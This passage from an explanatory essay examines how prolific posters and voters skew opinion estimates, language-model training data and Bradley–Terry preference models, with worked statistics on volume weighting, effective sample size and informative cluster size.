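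Prolific posters may lean toward either side or neither, but the evidence more consistently suggests that prolific political posters feel more strongly than everyone else. A model could get the balance between two parties about right from their posts and still greatly overestimate how much the parties' supporters dislike each other.

### Do 3% of Reddit accounts write a third of its content?

One claim about Reddit is that 3% of its accounts are toxic and write 33% of its content. Both numbers come from *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, a 2022 paper by Kumar, Hancock and colleagues. They scored comments from January 2020 to June 2021 with Perspective, a Google tool that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. They counted an account as abusive if it had ever posted a comment that scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity. This was true of 929,000 accounts, or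 3.1% of the total.

The 33% includes everything those accounts wrote, toxic or not. Only 14 million of their 559 million comments were toxic, even on a somewhat looser threshold of 0.8, so removing the abusive accounts from a data set would discard about 40 comments for each toxic one. Toxic comments made up 0.8% of all comments on Reddit.

Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data with other thresholds in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*. The share of accounts with at least one toxic comment was 3.1% at a threshold of 0.9, 13.9% at 0.8, 20.6% at 0.7 and 33.1% at 0.5. The looser thresholds catch many harmless comments. Kumar and colleagues hand-checked a sample of comments that scored above 0.5 from accounts with nothing above 0.9, and found that only 19% were toxic. But the 0.9 threshold misses a lot of real abuse, as they acknowledge,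 so 3% is probably too low.

A more basic problem with using this test to learn about prolific posters is that people who comment often have more chances to fail it. If each comment has a probability q of being toxic, an account with n comments fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose everyone on Reddit is equally rude and one comment in 1,000 is toxic, which is close to the 0.09% that Kumar and colleagues found with the strict threshold. An account with 10 comments then has about a 1% chance of counting as abusive, one with 100 comments has about a 10% chance, and one with 1,000 has about a 63% chance. The "abusive" accounts would write far more than their share of Reddit's comments even though they were no ruder than anyone else.

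Requiring more toxic comments makes the test favour prolific accounts even more. With a minimum of two, the account with 1,000 comments has a 26% chance of qualifying and the one with 10 comments has a 0.004% chance. Kumar and colleagues tried minimums of up to five to check whether the labels became more accurate, which is a separate issue.

A better comparison uses the rate of toxic comments. Kumar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.01 between how much an account posts and toxic behaviour. They also sorted 489,000 of the abusive accounts into three clusters. In the most toxic cluster, the median account had written only 25 comments, 18% of them toxic. In the least toxic cluster, the median account had written 521 comments, 2.4% of them toxic. The selection of accounts makes small ones look worse than they are, because an account needs at least one toxic comment to be included, and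 one comment is already 4% of the output of an account with 25. Still, there is no evidence here that a larger share of prolific commenters' comments are toxic than other people's.

People who read Reddit seem to make a related mistake. Across three surveys with 1,090 participants, Lee and colleagues found that Americans thought, on average, that about 41% of Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments. That is 13 times the actual share under a strict threshold for toxicity, but only 8 points above the share under the loosest one, so the size of the error depends heavily on the threshold. In the first survey, participants were nearly right in guessing that these accounts wrote 38% of Reddit's content, but they apparently didn't realise how few people can write that much.

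The mistake affected what people thought others wanted. In an experiment with 611 participants, Lee and colleagues told some of them the real figures and gave the others a history of Reddit to read. Participants generally underestimated how much other Americans shared their wish for less harmful content. Those who had learned the real figures underestimated this less, though they were no less cynical about people in general.

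### Frequent reviewers and ordinary customers

Reviews are the best place to look for differences in taste because they include numerical ratings. *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (2013) compared experienced and beginner reviewers on beer and wine review sites. Experienced reviewers rated almost all strong ales higher than beginners did, and almost all lagers lower. Both groups preferred India pale ales to lagers, but experienced reviewers did so more strongly, so giving their ratings more weight would have exaggerated the preference without reversing it.

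That difference would matter a great deal to a supermarket deciding how much lager to stock, though it might not matter much to a brewery choosing between two pale ales. Even the beginners' ratings are a poor guide for the supermarket, because people who rate beer online are not typical beer drinkers.

Customers who review without being asked also tend to give lower ratings than those who review after a reminder. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (2016) examined 238,809 reviews from four online retailers. Unprompted reviews averaged 3.88 stars, while those written after an email request averaged 4.3 and included far fewer one- and two-star ratings. Some of the difference may have arisen because unprompted reviewers could see other people's ratings on the websites as they wrote. Customers who answer such emails aren't a random sample either, so the 4.3 average may not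 reflect what the average customer thought.

This comparison is about whether people need prompting, not how many reviews they write, so it doesn't show that frequent reviewers are grumpier. Evidence on how often people review suggests the opposite. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024), on the restaurant-review site Yelp, cites earlier research in which extreme reviews, especially negative ones, came more often from people who weren't used to reviewing. People with middling experiences often don't write reviews.

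Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, collected over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Most platforms had many ratings at the top of the scale, some at the bottom and few in between. How lopsided the ratings were depended on how selective a platform's customers were about what they reviewed. Emailed requests for reviews seem to help. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) cites two studies, from 2021 and 2022, in which such requests made ratings less extreme or brought in more customers with moderate experiences.

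Frequent reviewers can therefore have unusual tastes and still give a fairer account of their own experiences than occasional reviewers do. Suppose Ann and Ben each eat 20 restaurant meals, two of them terrible. Ann reviews all 20 meals, while Ben reviews only one of his terrible ones. Volume weighting gives a terrible-meal share of 3 out of 21, or 14%, close to the true 10%. Author weighting averages Ann's 10% with Ben's 100% to give 55%, because Ben's one unrepresentative review counts as much as all 20 of Ann's.

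## How posts and votes become learned preferences

The program that read the tram forum only counted posts. AI developers usually infer preferences less directly, by training a language model on people's writing or a preference model on their votes. People who post or vote a lot gain influence in both cases, but in different ways.

### Training a language model on web text

A language model estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the tokens so far. For each token in the training data, the loss is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to that token. Training adjusts the model to minimize the sum of these losses.

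Suppose every post on the tram forum contains the words "the town should pay for more", followed by either "trams" or "buses". Author i writes this nᵢ times and ends with "trams" in a share yᵢ of cases. If the model gives "trams" a probability of q, the total loss at this word is:

- loss = −Σ nᵢ × [yᵢ log q + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − q)]

The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to q is zero, at q = Σ nᵢyᵢ ÷ Σ nᵢ. This is the volume-weighted share, which is 64% for the tram forum. By the same reasoning, the model with the lowest possible loss on text in general is a mixture of all the authors, each weighted by how many words they wrote.

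A language model learns only from the text its developers keep. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, OpenAI collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so Reddit users chose pages that other people had written. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used to pick web pages for the next model, GPT-3. The filter scores a page by how much it resembles books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit. When the researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, it gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

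Among opinion pieces, doubling an article's length raised its score by about 9 percentage points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by about 5. If the filter treats forum posts the same way, people who write long posts supply more text, and the filter keeps a larger share of that text.

It is unclear how much of this text comes from prolific authors. In an open copy of GPT-2's training data, 1% of web domains supplied 75% of the documents, but a domain such as the BBC's has many authors. Counts like those for Wikipedia's editors are hard to make for the rest of the text because, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, the documents usually lack information about their authors. There seems to be no published figure for the share of a large training corpus written by its most prolific 1% of authors.

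Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages, often supplies most of a model's training text. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) write in *What's in the Box?* that it over-represents young English speakers from developed countries. This is plausible, but they infer it from who has internet access and didn't examine who wrote the pages.

### How a prompt changes whose views come out

A language model doesn't apply one fixed mixture to everything. It predicts each word from the words before it, so an author's weight in a given context depends on how often that author writes in that context. Three prompts on the tram forum would get three different answers from a model with the lowest possible loss:

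| Text before the question of trams or buses | Who writes it | Probability of "trams" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that identifies the author | Everyone who posts, in proportion to their posts | 64% |
| "Headway", a planners' word for the time between buses | 400 posts by the busiest members, 10 by others | 69% |
| "Hello all, this is my first post" | Each of the 500 posters, once | 46% |

The figures assume that neither phrase is related to people's views within each group. Each author writes the words in the last prompt exactly once, so volume doesn't affect the answer, which is the same as under author weighting. The answer to the prompt with "headway" reflects almost entirely the views of the busiest members, and the person who typed it may not realise this. When a prompt contains no clue about who is speaking, as with many ordinary questions to a chatbot, the answer reflects the full volume-weighted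 mixture of views.

There is some evidence that context works this way for opinions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models' answers with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. Asking a model in the language of a country's questionnaire moved its answers towards the opinions of people in that country, more effectively than existing steering methods did. Language is a strong clue about the speaker, but it doesn't indicate how often the speaker posts.

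Real models only approximate the mixture. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) gave three families of open models the first few tokens of passages from their own training data and compared the models' continuations with the real ones. The models' continuations varied less in every test. On one measure, which is roughly a count of distinguishable continuations, Olmo's training data scored 339. The model itself scored 297 when it drew tokens at random according to its own probabilities and 219 when it always chose the most likely token.

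The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the experiment is a weak test of opinions. But in the tram forum example, a model that gives "trams" a probability of 64% and always chooses the most likely token would write "trams" every time, and its answers would never reflect the 36% of posts that favour buses.

### Whose opinions language models express

After this first stage, called pre-training, developers train a model further on examples of good answers and on comparisons between answers. A finished chatbot's opinions may therefore come from any of these stages.

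In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six data sets and had other language models label them left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the pre-training documents were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. The ratio was higher in Olmo's post-training data, at 6.3 to 1 for example answers and 4.5 to 1 for comparisons.

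The researchers also asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European websites that help people decide how to vote, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times, in different wordings. They then compared the models' positions on eight policy issues with the positions in their training documents and found an average correlation of 0.88.

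Each correlation, however, rests on only eight points, and the one for Pythia (0.66) was not statistically significant. The pre-training data sets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's positions would probably have matched another model's training data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they haven't shown that changing the data would change the models' opinions.

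Later training seems to have strengthened Olmo's positions more than it redirected them. On five of the eight issues, the stance in the example answers was significantly stronger than in the pre-training data, always in the same direction. The correlation between data and model rose only from 0.91 to 0.96. Of the three models, only Olmo had public data for every stage, so other models may have changed more.

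None of this isolates the effect of prolific authors. Ceron and colleagues counted documents, so fifty columns by one writer affect their results as much as one column each by fifty writers. The leftward tilt might come from prolific writers, from the kinds of people who publish online at all, or from the developers' choice of what to keep. Judging whether a ratio of 1.7 to 1 is a bias also requires knowing the ratio in the target population.

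Other researchers give a model multiple-choice survey questions and compare its answers with those of different groups of people. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes this method as common and cites a 2023 paper by Santurkar and colleagues as an example. The 2026 paper compares models with ten groups, defined by characteristics such as gender, politics and nationality. This kind of comparison can show that a model answers more like one nationality than another, but not whether it answers like people who post a lot, because surveys rarely ask how often respondents post. Isolating the effect of prolific posters would require training two models on the same posts, one of them with each author weighted equally.

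### Preference models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A vote on a forum is a judgement of somebody else's writing, so votes can teach a model which of two texts people favour. Most preference models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each text gets a score s, and the probability that people prefer text A to text B is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

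- P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

With equal scores, each option has a 50% chance of winning a comparison. An option that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88% chance. Adding 5 to every score leaves these chances unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. For each comparison in the training data, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave the actual winner. Training minimises the sum of these losses over all comparisons. If A and B meet 100 times and A wins 64 of them, the loss on those comparisons is lowest when A scores log(64 ÷ 36), or about 0.58, higher than B.

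Like the token loss, this sum weights every observation equally, so people who supply more comparisons have more influence on the scores. The difference in scores also doesn't show how much people disagree. It is 0.58 whether everyone mildly prefers A and would choose it 64% of the time, or 64% of people always choose A and the rest strongly dislike it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the model "deliberately minimal" and says it is useful because its loss is simple, not because it captures every source of variation in preferences.

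Developers mainly use the scores either to choose which of a language model's answers to show or to train the model to write answers that score highly. The first method always shows the highest-scoring answer, even if it leads the next one by only 0.58 and people chose the other answer in 36% of comparisons. Developers still use the formula. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, describes using it to train a reward model with 72 billion parameters on people's choices between pairs of answers.

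### Turning forum votes into comparisons

Paying people to compare answers is expensive, and forums have already collected millions of votes for free. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used such votes for *preference-model pre-training*, in which a model learns from a large number of forum comparisons before it learns from a small number made for the purpose. Their data had three sources:

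| Source | Training pairs | Which text counted as better |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 5.8 million | The answer with the higher score, based on upvotes |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more upvotes |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The text after an editor had undone suspected vandalism |

For Stack Exchange, the score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted the answer. An answer with 7 upvotes scored 3, or 4 if accepted, the same as an unaccepted answer with 15 upvotes. The asker's acceptance could count as much as eight other people's votes. In the Wikipedia data, a single editor's decision to undo a change determined which version counted as better, so editors who spend a lot of time removing vandalism supplied more of the comparisons.

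Early Reddit comments get more votes because more people see them. The Stanford Human Preferences data set (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues built from Reddit, therefore includes a pair of comments only when the later one has the higher score. If somebody answers a cooking question at nine o'clock and gets 12 points, and somebody else answers at noon and gets 20, SHP counts the noon answer as better. If the scores were reversed, SHP would leave the pair out, since the earlier answer's lead might only reflect the extra three hours.

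SHP contains about 386,000 comparisons from 18 subreddits. When a model is trained on all of them, each subreddit influences it in proportion to its number of usable pairs. The cooking forum askculinary has 50,367 pairs, while askhistorians has only 3,541. A later version, Stanford NLP's SHP-2, adds Stack Exchange data and has more than a million rows.

The preferences in SHP come from Reddit users, who, according to Stanford's description of the dataset, are disproportionately male and mostly from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. Their votes are not independent, because users can see a comment's score before they vote and a high score attracts more upvotes. Someone who regularly votes early may therefore affect scores by more than their own votes.

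### Who writes the answers and who votes on them

A prolific writer and a prolific voter affect a preference model differently. Someone who answers 5,000 questions on Stack Exchange influences what kinds of answers appear in the training data, but the model learns to prefer those answers only if other people vote for them. If voters dislike them, the model learns from 5,000 examples that such answers are bad.

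Voters decide which answer wins. Each account has one vote per answer, so everyone who votes on an answer counts equally, as did everyone who recommended a page in Phoaks. But someone who votes on 10,000 answers affects 10,000 scores across the site. Voting takes far less effort than writing, so voters may well include people who never post. Outsiders can't easily tell whether voting is more concentrated among a few people than posting is, because Reddit and Stack Exchange publish vote totals without the voters' names.

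The writer's identity can also matter, because the Reddit text that Askell and colleagues prepared included each commenter's alias. If an alias stayed the same from post to post, the model could learn that comments by certain well-known users tend to win, whatever those comments contain.

Turning vote totals into a winner and a loser also exaggerates majorities. Suppose 101 people each vote for one of two answers, one favouring trams and the other buses, and each voter has a 60% chance of choosing trams. The tram answer will win about 98% of the time. A model trained only on winners learns a score difference of log(98 ÷ 2), or about 3.9, while a model trained on the individual votes would learn log(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.4. If the extra support for trams comes from a few very active voters, they can tip nearly every comparison.

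*VPO* (2024) reduces this problem by using the vote totals to set the model's target probability, so a narrow win can teach it a weaker preference than a wide one. This keeps more of the information in the votes, but each vote still counts the same, whoever cast it.

### Limits per post, per author and per voter

The people who build these data sets worry about concentration, but mainly in popular threads. The number of comments per Reddit post follows a Pareto distribution, according to Stanford, so a few huge threads could dominate SHP. Its builders therefore collected at most 50 comments per post. Fifty comments can still form 1,225 pairs, and a single comment can appear in 49 of them. They suggest limiting the number of pairs from each post during training, and used no more than five in their own example. *VPO* follows the same limit and calls it a convention.

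Others get a similar result by sampling. Askell and colleagues took one pair from each Stack Exchange question or Reddit post. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), which used 905,000 Stack Exchange posts, picked questions at random so that those with many answers would not dominate.

Limiting the number of pairs per thread does little to restrain a prolific author. Someone who answers one question a day for ten years appears in about 3,650 threads, so a limit of five pairs per thread still allows that person up to 18,250 comparisons. The descriptions of SHP and of the data that Askell and colleagues used mention no limit per author or per voter. SHP excludes comments by moderators and by whoever started the thread, which removes some very active people, but only because of their role.

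Adding a per-author limit to SHP would take some work. Each row gives the two comments and their scores, times and IDs, but not their authors. Researchers with access to a Reddit archive could use the IDs to look up who wrote the comments, but not who voted on them.

### Forum votes and chatbot comparisons in current use

Developers still train on forum votes, and on a larger scale than in 2021. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange for *WorldPM*, a project of Alibaba's Qwen team. They first trained smaller models on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Quora and Reddit and tested how well each could predict the choices of people who compare chatbots on the website Arena, a task where random guessing would be right half the time.

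| Source of the votes | Arena users' choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% |
| Quora | 60.2% |
| Reddit | 55.1% |

One forum's votes are thus a fairly poor guide to another group's choices. Stack Exchange also did better than the other two forums on tests with correct answers, and the team used only Stack Exchange for the full-sized models.

More data helped these models spot factual errors and helped the larger ones recognise correct answers, but it didn't consistently improve their performance on questions of taste. Wang and colleagues suggest that the people and AI systems whose judgements serve as the standard in these tests favour long or elaborately formatted answers, while the model becomes more neutral about style as it trains. Another possibility is that Stack Exchange's voters want different things from an answer, in which case more of their votes wouldn't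 help.

The team used the result as the starting point for a reward model in its own chatbot training. Scores on its internal tests rose from 56.6 to 64.5 for coding and from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing, but only from 70.3 to 71.4 for open-ended questions.

In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues say they want to build a "unified representation of human preferences" and depend less on the judgements of a small number of people. Forum votes may well involve more people than paid comparisons do, but the team's analysis of its data covers reply length, upvotes and the number of replies per question, and doesn't report how many people voted or how unequally the votes were spread among them. Models trained only on the mathematics site did about as well as those trained on all of Stack Exchange, and the team concluded that preferences carry over from one subject to another. Stanford warns of nearly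 the opposite for SHP, saying that a model trained on cooking questions does badly on questions about cars. Both could be right if the tests in *WorldPM* mostly reward correctness, which users of any technical forum would value.

Votes from Arena avoid some of the problems with forums. A user asks a question, reads two chatbots' answers and picks the better one. No human writes the answers, so a user's influence depends only on how often they ask and vote. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 155,577 of these choices. They learned a weight for each choice based on how much it helped the model on a small set of trusted examples. The weights depend on the text of the question and answers, not on who voted, so identical comparisons from a first-time visitor and the site's most frequent voter get the same weight.

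Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, also chose between the same pairs of answers. A mixture of human and AI choices, with learned weights, worked better than either alone. But Gemini presumably learned much of what it prefers from text that people wrote, so prolific authors' opinions can also affect a preference model's scores through the AI choices, even if those authors have never voted on anything.

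### Reading opinions and norms directly

The simplest approach is to label each post's opinion and add up the labels. Companies do this when they track whether people mention a product favourably. Ceron and colleagues used a formula of this kind to measure the stance of their training data on each policy:

- stance = (S − O) ÷ (S + O)

Here S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. The result runs from −1 to 1. On the tram forum, counting posts gives (6,400 − 3,600) ÷ 10,000, or 0.28 in favour of trams. Counting authors gives (230 − 270) ÷ 500, or −0.08.

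Training in this approach, if there is any, only makes the labels more accurate. Ceron and colleagues checked their labels against 200 hand-labelled documents. When the classifier said that a document took a position on environmental protection, it was right 85% of the time, compared with 69% for law and order. Better labels wouldn't correct the tram forum's 0.28, because the weights apply only when somebody adds up the labels. Counting documents suited the researchers' purpose of describing the text a model takes in.

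Moral judgements can come from forums too. On the subreddit AmItheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and other users decide who was in the wrong. Askell and colleagues left it out of their Reddit data because it overlapped with Commonsense Morality, a set of moral judgements they planned to use later to train and test their models. A model that learns from such a corpus learns to predict the forum's verdicts, which are decided by the users who comment and vote there. No one seems to have published how many people those verdicts came from, or how many verdicts the busiest users helped to decide. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the corpus reflects a broad public or a few thousand frequent users.

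A newer option is to give a language model a batch of posts and ask what the community wants. Members who post more are then likely to have more posts in the batch. Suppose the council gives a chatbot 200 of the forum's 10,000 posts, picked at random. About 160 of them will come from the busiest 100 members. About 80 of those members will have at least one post in the sample, compared with only about 38 of the other 400 people who post. Most of the forum's posters will therefore be missing, and the chatbot can't tell this from the text unless the council includes the authors' names.

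The chatbot also has opinions from its training, and if the sample is ambiguous, it may fill the gaps with what people on the web usually say about trams. It may not count posts when it writes the summary, so a single well-argued post about wheelchair access could get as much space as thirty short complaints about fares. This can help when the council wants to know which arguments exist, but it makes the summary a poor substitute for a poll, because the weight of each author depends on how the model processes the posts and not on a rule the council could inspect.

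## How much bias unequal posting produces

A language model's loss, a preference model's loss and a simple tally of posts all give more influence to people who supply more data. How much this shifts an estimate depends on how unequally people post, how much their views vary, and how closely their views are related to how much they post.

Suppose that 1,000 people post on a site about two options, A and B. One hundred of them post 36 times each and the other 900 post once, so the most prolific tenth writes 3,600 of the 4,500 posts. That is 80%, the same share as on Twitter in 2018. If 70% of the prolific posters and 45% of the others prefer A, then only 475 people (70 + 405), or 47.5%, prefer A, but 2,925 posts (2,520 + 405), or 65%, favour it.

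### The covariance identity

As before, person i writes nᵢ posts. Here yᵢ is 1 if that person favours A and 0 if the person favours B. Dividing the top and bottom of the volume-weighted mean, Σ nᵢyᵢ ÷ Σ nᵢ, by the number of people turns it into mean(ny) ÷ mean(n). The covariance of n and y is mean(ny) − mean(n) × mean(y), so subtracting the per-person mean, mean(y), leaves:

- volume-weighted mean − per-person mean = Cov(n, y) ÷ mean(n)

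A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of n divided by its mean is the coefficient of variation, or CV, which measures how unequal posting is relative to the average. If r is the correlation between how much people post and what they prefer, then:

- volume-weighted mean − per-person mean = r × SD(y) × CV(n)

In the example, people post 4.5 times on average with a standard deviation of 10.5, so the CV is 2.33. The standard deviation of their views is 0.50 and the correlation is 0.15. Multiplying the last three numbers gives 0.175, which is the 17.5-point difference between 47.5% and 65%. A correlation of 0.15 is weak by most standards, since differences in posting account for about 2% of the variation in views, but it is enough to reverse the majority here.

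The identity is pure algebra, so it holds for any group of people and any pattern of posting. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, traces the idea to Hartley and Ross (1954) and credits Senn (2007) with using the weighted version to examine how researchers combine results from several studies. The two-group formula used for the tram forum is a special case and gives the same answer here: (0.8 − 0.1) × (70 − 45) = 17.5 points.

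This algebra is valid only if yᵢ is right, which requires that each post express its author's view and that the software read it correctly. Suppose the software misreads a tenth of the posts on each side. A's share of the posts then falls from 65% to 62%, and its share of the people rises from 47.5% to 48%. Both move towards 50%, so the gap between them shrinks from 17.5 points to 14, even though the data are less accurate.

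*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to a paper on surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, criticises Meng's framework for leaving out every source of survey error except sampling bias. Meng does state that the framework applies only if the recorded answers can be trusted, but the objection is serious for posts, because nobody asked the people who wrote them what they prefer.

### How different prolific posters have to be

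The table keeps the same pattern of posting and changes only the views of the two groups.

| Prolific posters who favour A | Others who favour A | Share of people | Share of posts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 45% | 47.5% | 65% | +17.5 points |
| 70% | 65% | 65.5% | 69% | +3.5 points |
| 47.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 0 |
| 45% | 70% | 67.5% | 50% | −17.5 points |

The second row uses the gap that Wojcik and Hughes found on Twitter when they asked whether immigrants strengthen the country. The resulting error of 3.5 points is about as large as the margin of error in an ordinary opinion poll and does not change which side is ahead. The third row has no error, although posting is just as unequal as in the first. The last row shows the opposite problem, a two-to-one majority that looks like a tie.

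If 47.5% of people favour A, and support for A is 3.6 points higher among prolific posters than among everyone else, A gets 50% of the posts. The correlation in that case is about 0.02. Differences as small as those Pew measured could therefore produce the wrong winner on a close question, but not on a lopsided one.

A preference model could learn from these posts by treating each as a comparison that A or B wins. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's score minus B's would be log(47.5 ÷ 52.5), or about −0.10, if each person counted once. If every post counted, it would be log(65 ÷ 35), or about +0.62, so the model would rank A above B.

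The correlation alone is a poor guide to the size of the bias. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 people are prolific and that they post 396 times each, which again comes to 80% of the posts. If the two groups' views are still 70% and 45% for A, the difference between posts and people grows slightly, to about 20 points. The correlation falls to 0.05 because so few people are prolific, while the CV rises from 2.3 to 7.9. Meng mentions that Senn called a correlation of this size (−0.05) "extremely modest". Kumar and colleagues reported an even smaller correlation, 0.01, between posting and toxic behaviour on Reddit. That is probably negligible, but on a site where the CV was 10 it could shift an average by a tenth of a standard deviation.

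### The effective number of authors

Volume weighting also makes an estimate less precise, even if prolific posters have the same views as everyone else. Suppose the 1,000 people are a random sample from a much larger site. If they all count equally, the variance of the estimate is σ² ÷ 1,000, where σ² is the variance of people's views. If they count in proportion to their posts, it is σ² × Σ nᵢ² ÷ (Σ nᵢ)². The *effective number of authors* is the number of equally weighted authors that would give the same variance:

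- effective number of authors = (Σ nᵢ)² ÷ Σ nᵢ²

In the example, the effective sample size is 4,500² ÷ 130,500, or about 155. The 95% margin of error is about 8 points, compared with 3 points for 1,000 equally weighted people. An analyst who mistook the 4,500 posts for 4,500 people would report 65%, give or take 1.5 points. Using the right margin wouldn't fix the estimate, because the range from 57% to 73% still excludes 47.5%.

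Survey statisticians do this calculation with Leslie Kish's *design effect*, the factor by which a survey's design inflates the variance of an estimate. For unequal weights, the usual formula is 1 + CV², according to CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide for R users. Dividing the number of people by this factor gives the effective number, which is again about 155 (1,000 ÷ (1 + 2.33²)).

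In *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, Kalton, Brick and Lê describe a country with 80% of its population in one region and 20% in another. A survey interviews 1,000 people in each region so that it can describe both, and gives people in the larger region four times the weight when estimating a national average. The design effect is 1.36, so the estimate from 2,000 interviews is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 1,471. The weighting reduces precision but keeps the larger region from being underrepresented. Volume weighting on the fictional site has a design effect of 6.4, and it creates an imbalance among people instead of correcting one.

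Little and Vartivarian (2005) point out in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* that Kish's formula measures variance, not bias. The formula also assumes that people's answers vary by about the same amount whatever their weight. The 155 therefore measures only random error. An unbiased poll of 155 people would usually put support for A between 40% and 55%, which is much more useful than an estimate centred on 65%.

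Collecting more posts from the same authors fixes neither problem. If everyone posts ten times as much, there are 45,000 posts, but the CV and the correlation don't change, so the estimate is still 17.5 points too high and the effective number of authors is still only 155. Only the false margin of error shrinks, from 1.5 points to 0.5. If only the prolific posters double their output, the bias grows to 19.7 points and the effective number of authors falls to 126.

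Adding new authors improves precision. With 10,000 people who post in the same pattern, there are about 1,550 effective authors and the margin of error falls to 2.5 points, but the bias stays at 17.5 points. With the smaller, Pew-sized gap, bias and random error are similar in size at 1,000 people, but bias is the main problem at 10,000.

### Why a heavy tail makes larger samples more unequal

The CV may rise as the sample grows. For most quantities, such as height, a larger sample gives a better estimate of a fixed CV. But when a few people post enormous amounts, a larger sample is more likely to include someone who posts far more than anyone in the smaller one. That person raises the standard deviation much more than the mean, so the CV goes up.

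If posts per person follow a Pareto distribution with exponent a, the most prolific of m people posts roughly m^(1/a) times as much as the least prolific. When a is between 1 and 2, the total number of posts grows in proportion to m, but the sum of the squared post counts grows faster, as m^(2/a), because the few most prolific people dominate it. The effective number of authors therefore grows only as m² ÷ m^(2/a), or m^(2 − 2/a), and the CV grows as m^(1/a − 1/2).

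If the exponent a were 1.11, which fits the top tenth's share of tweets in 2018, a thousandfold increase in users would increase the effective number of authors only about fourfold. If a were 1.53, as measured on Bluesky, the effective number would increase about 120-fold. It would grow in proportion to the number of users only if a were above 2.

The bias, by contrast, can't exceed 100 points, because it is the difference between two percentages. If the groups' views stay the same, the correlation falls as the CV rises, and their product settles at a fixed value. This is why the version with ten prolific posters had a correlation of only 0.05 but a bias of about 20 points. But that version had only 16 effective authors, and each of the ten wrote 8% of the posts. If one of them switched from A to B, support for A would fall by 8 points when counted by posts and by a tenth of a point when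 counted by people.

The same problem arises with companies. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that the ups and downs of individual firms don't cancel out in a large economy if firm sizes have a fat tail, and estimated that the 100 largest American firms account for about a third of the variation in the country's output growth. Similarly, a site's apparent opinion could swing for reasons that concern only its prolific posters.

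The problem is probably less severe on real sites than the Pareto formula implies. Under the truncated power law that often fitted Fandom's wikis better, the CV stops rising once the sample is large enough to include people near the upper limit on posting. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a study of data collected passively from social systems, also relies on a power law. It concedes that its results may not apply exactly, but argues that their general implications hold as long as activity is heavy-tailed. That seems right for forums too, though the thousandfold figures above are better read as a warning than as a forecast.

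### Per post and per person as different questions

Medical statisticians call this pattern *informative cluster size*. A cluster is a group of related observations, such as the teeth in one person's mouth, and its size is informative if it is related to the outcome. On a forum, each author's posts form a cluster. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) describes a dental study in which poor diet causes people to lose teeth. If poor diet also causes decay, people with fewer teeth will tend to have a larger share of decayed ones.

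Suppose one patient has 28 teeth, 2 of them decayed, and another has 7 teeth, 3 of them decayed. Of the 35 teeth, 5 are decayed, or 14%. Averaging the two patients' rates (7% and 43%) gives 25%. Seaman and colleagues describe the 14% as an inference about all members and the 25% as an inference about a typical member of a typical cluster. If N is the size of a cluster and Y is the outcome for one of its members picked at random, the two averages are E(NY) ÷ E(N) and E(Y). These are the volume-weighted and per-person means, respectively.

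Seaman and colleagues consider either average a reasonable target. A dentist estimating how many fillings to order needs the 14%, while a public-health official comparing patients may prefer the 25%. The same choice arises in trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment, where *CRT-Estimands Framework* distinguishes an effect that counts every individual equally from one that counts every cluster equally. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, warn that a method designed to estimate one of these effects can give a biased estimate of the other.

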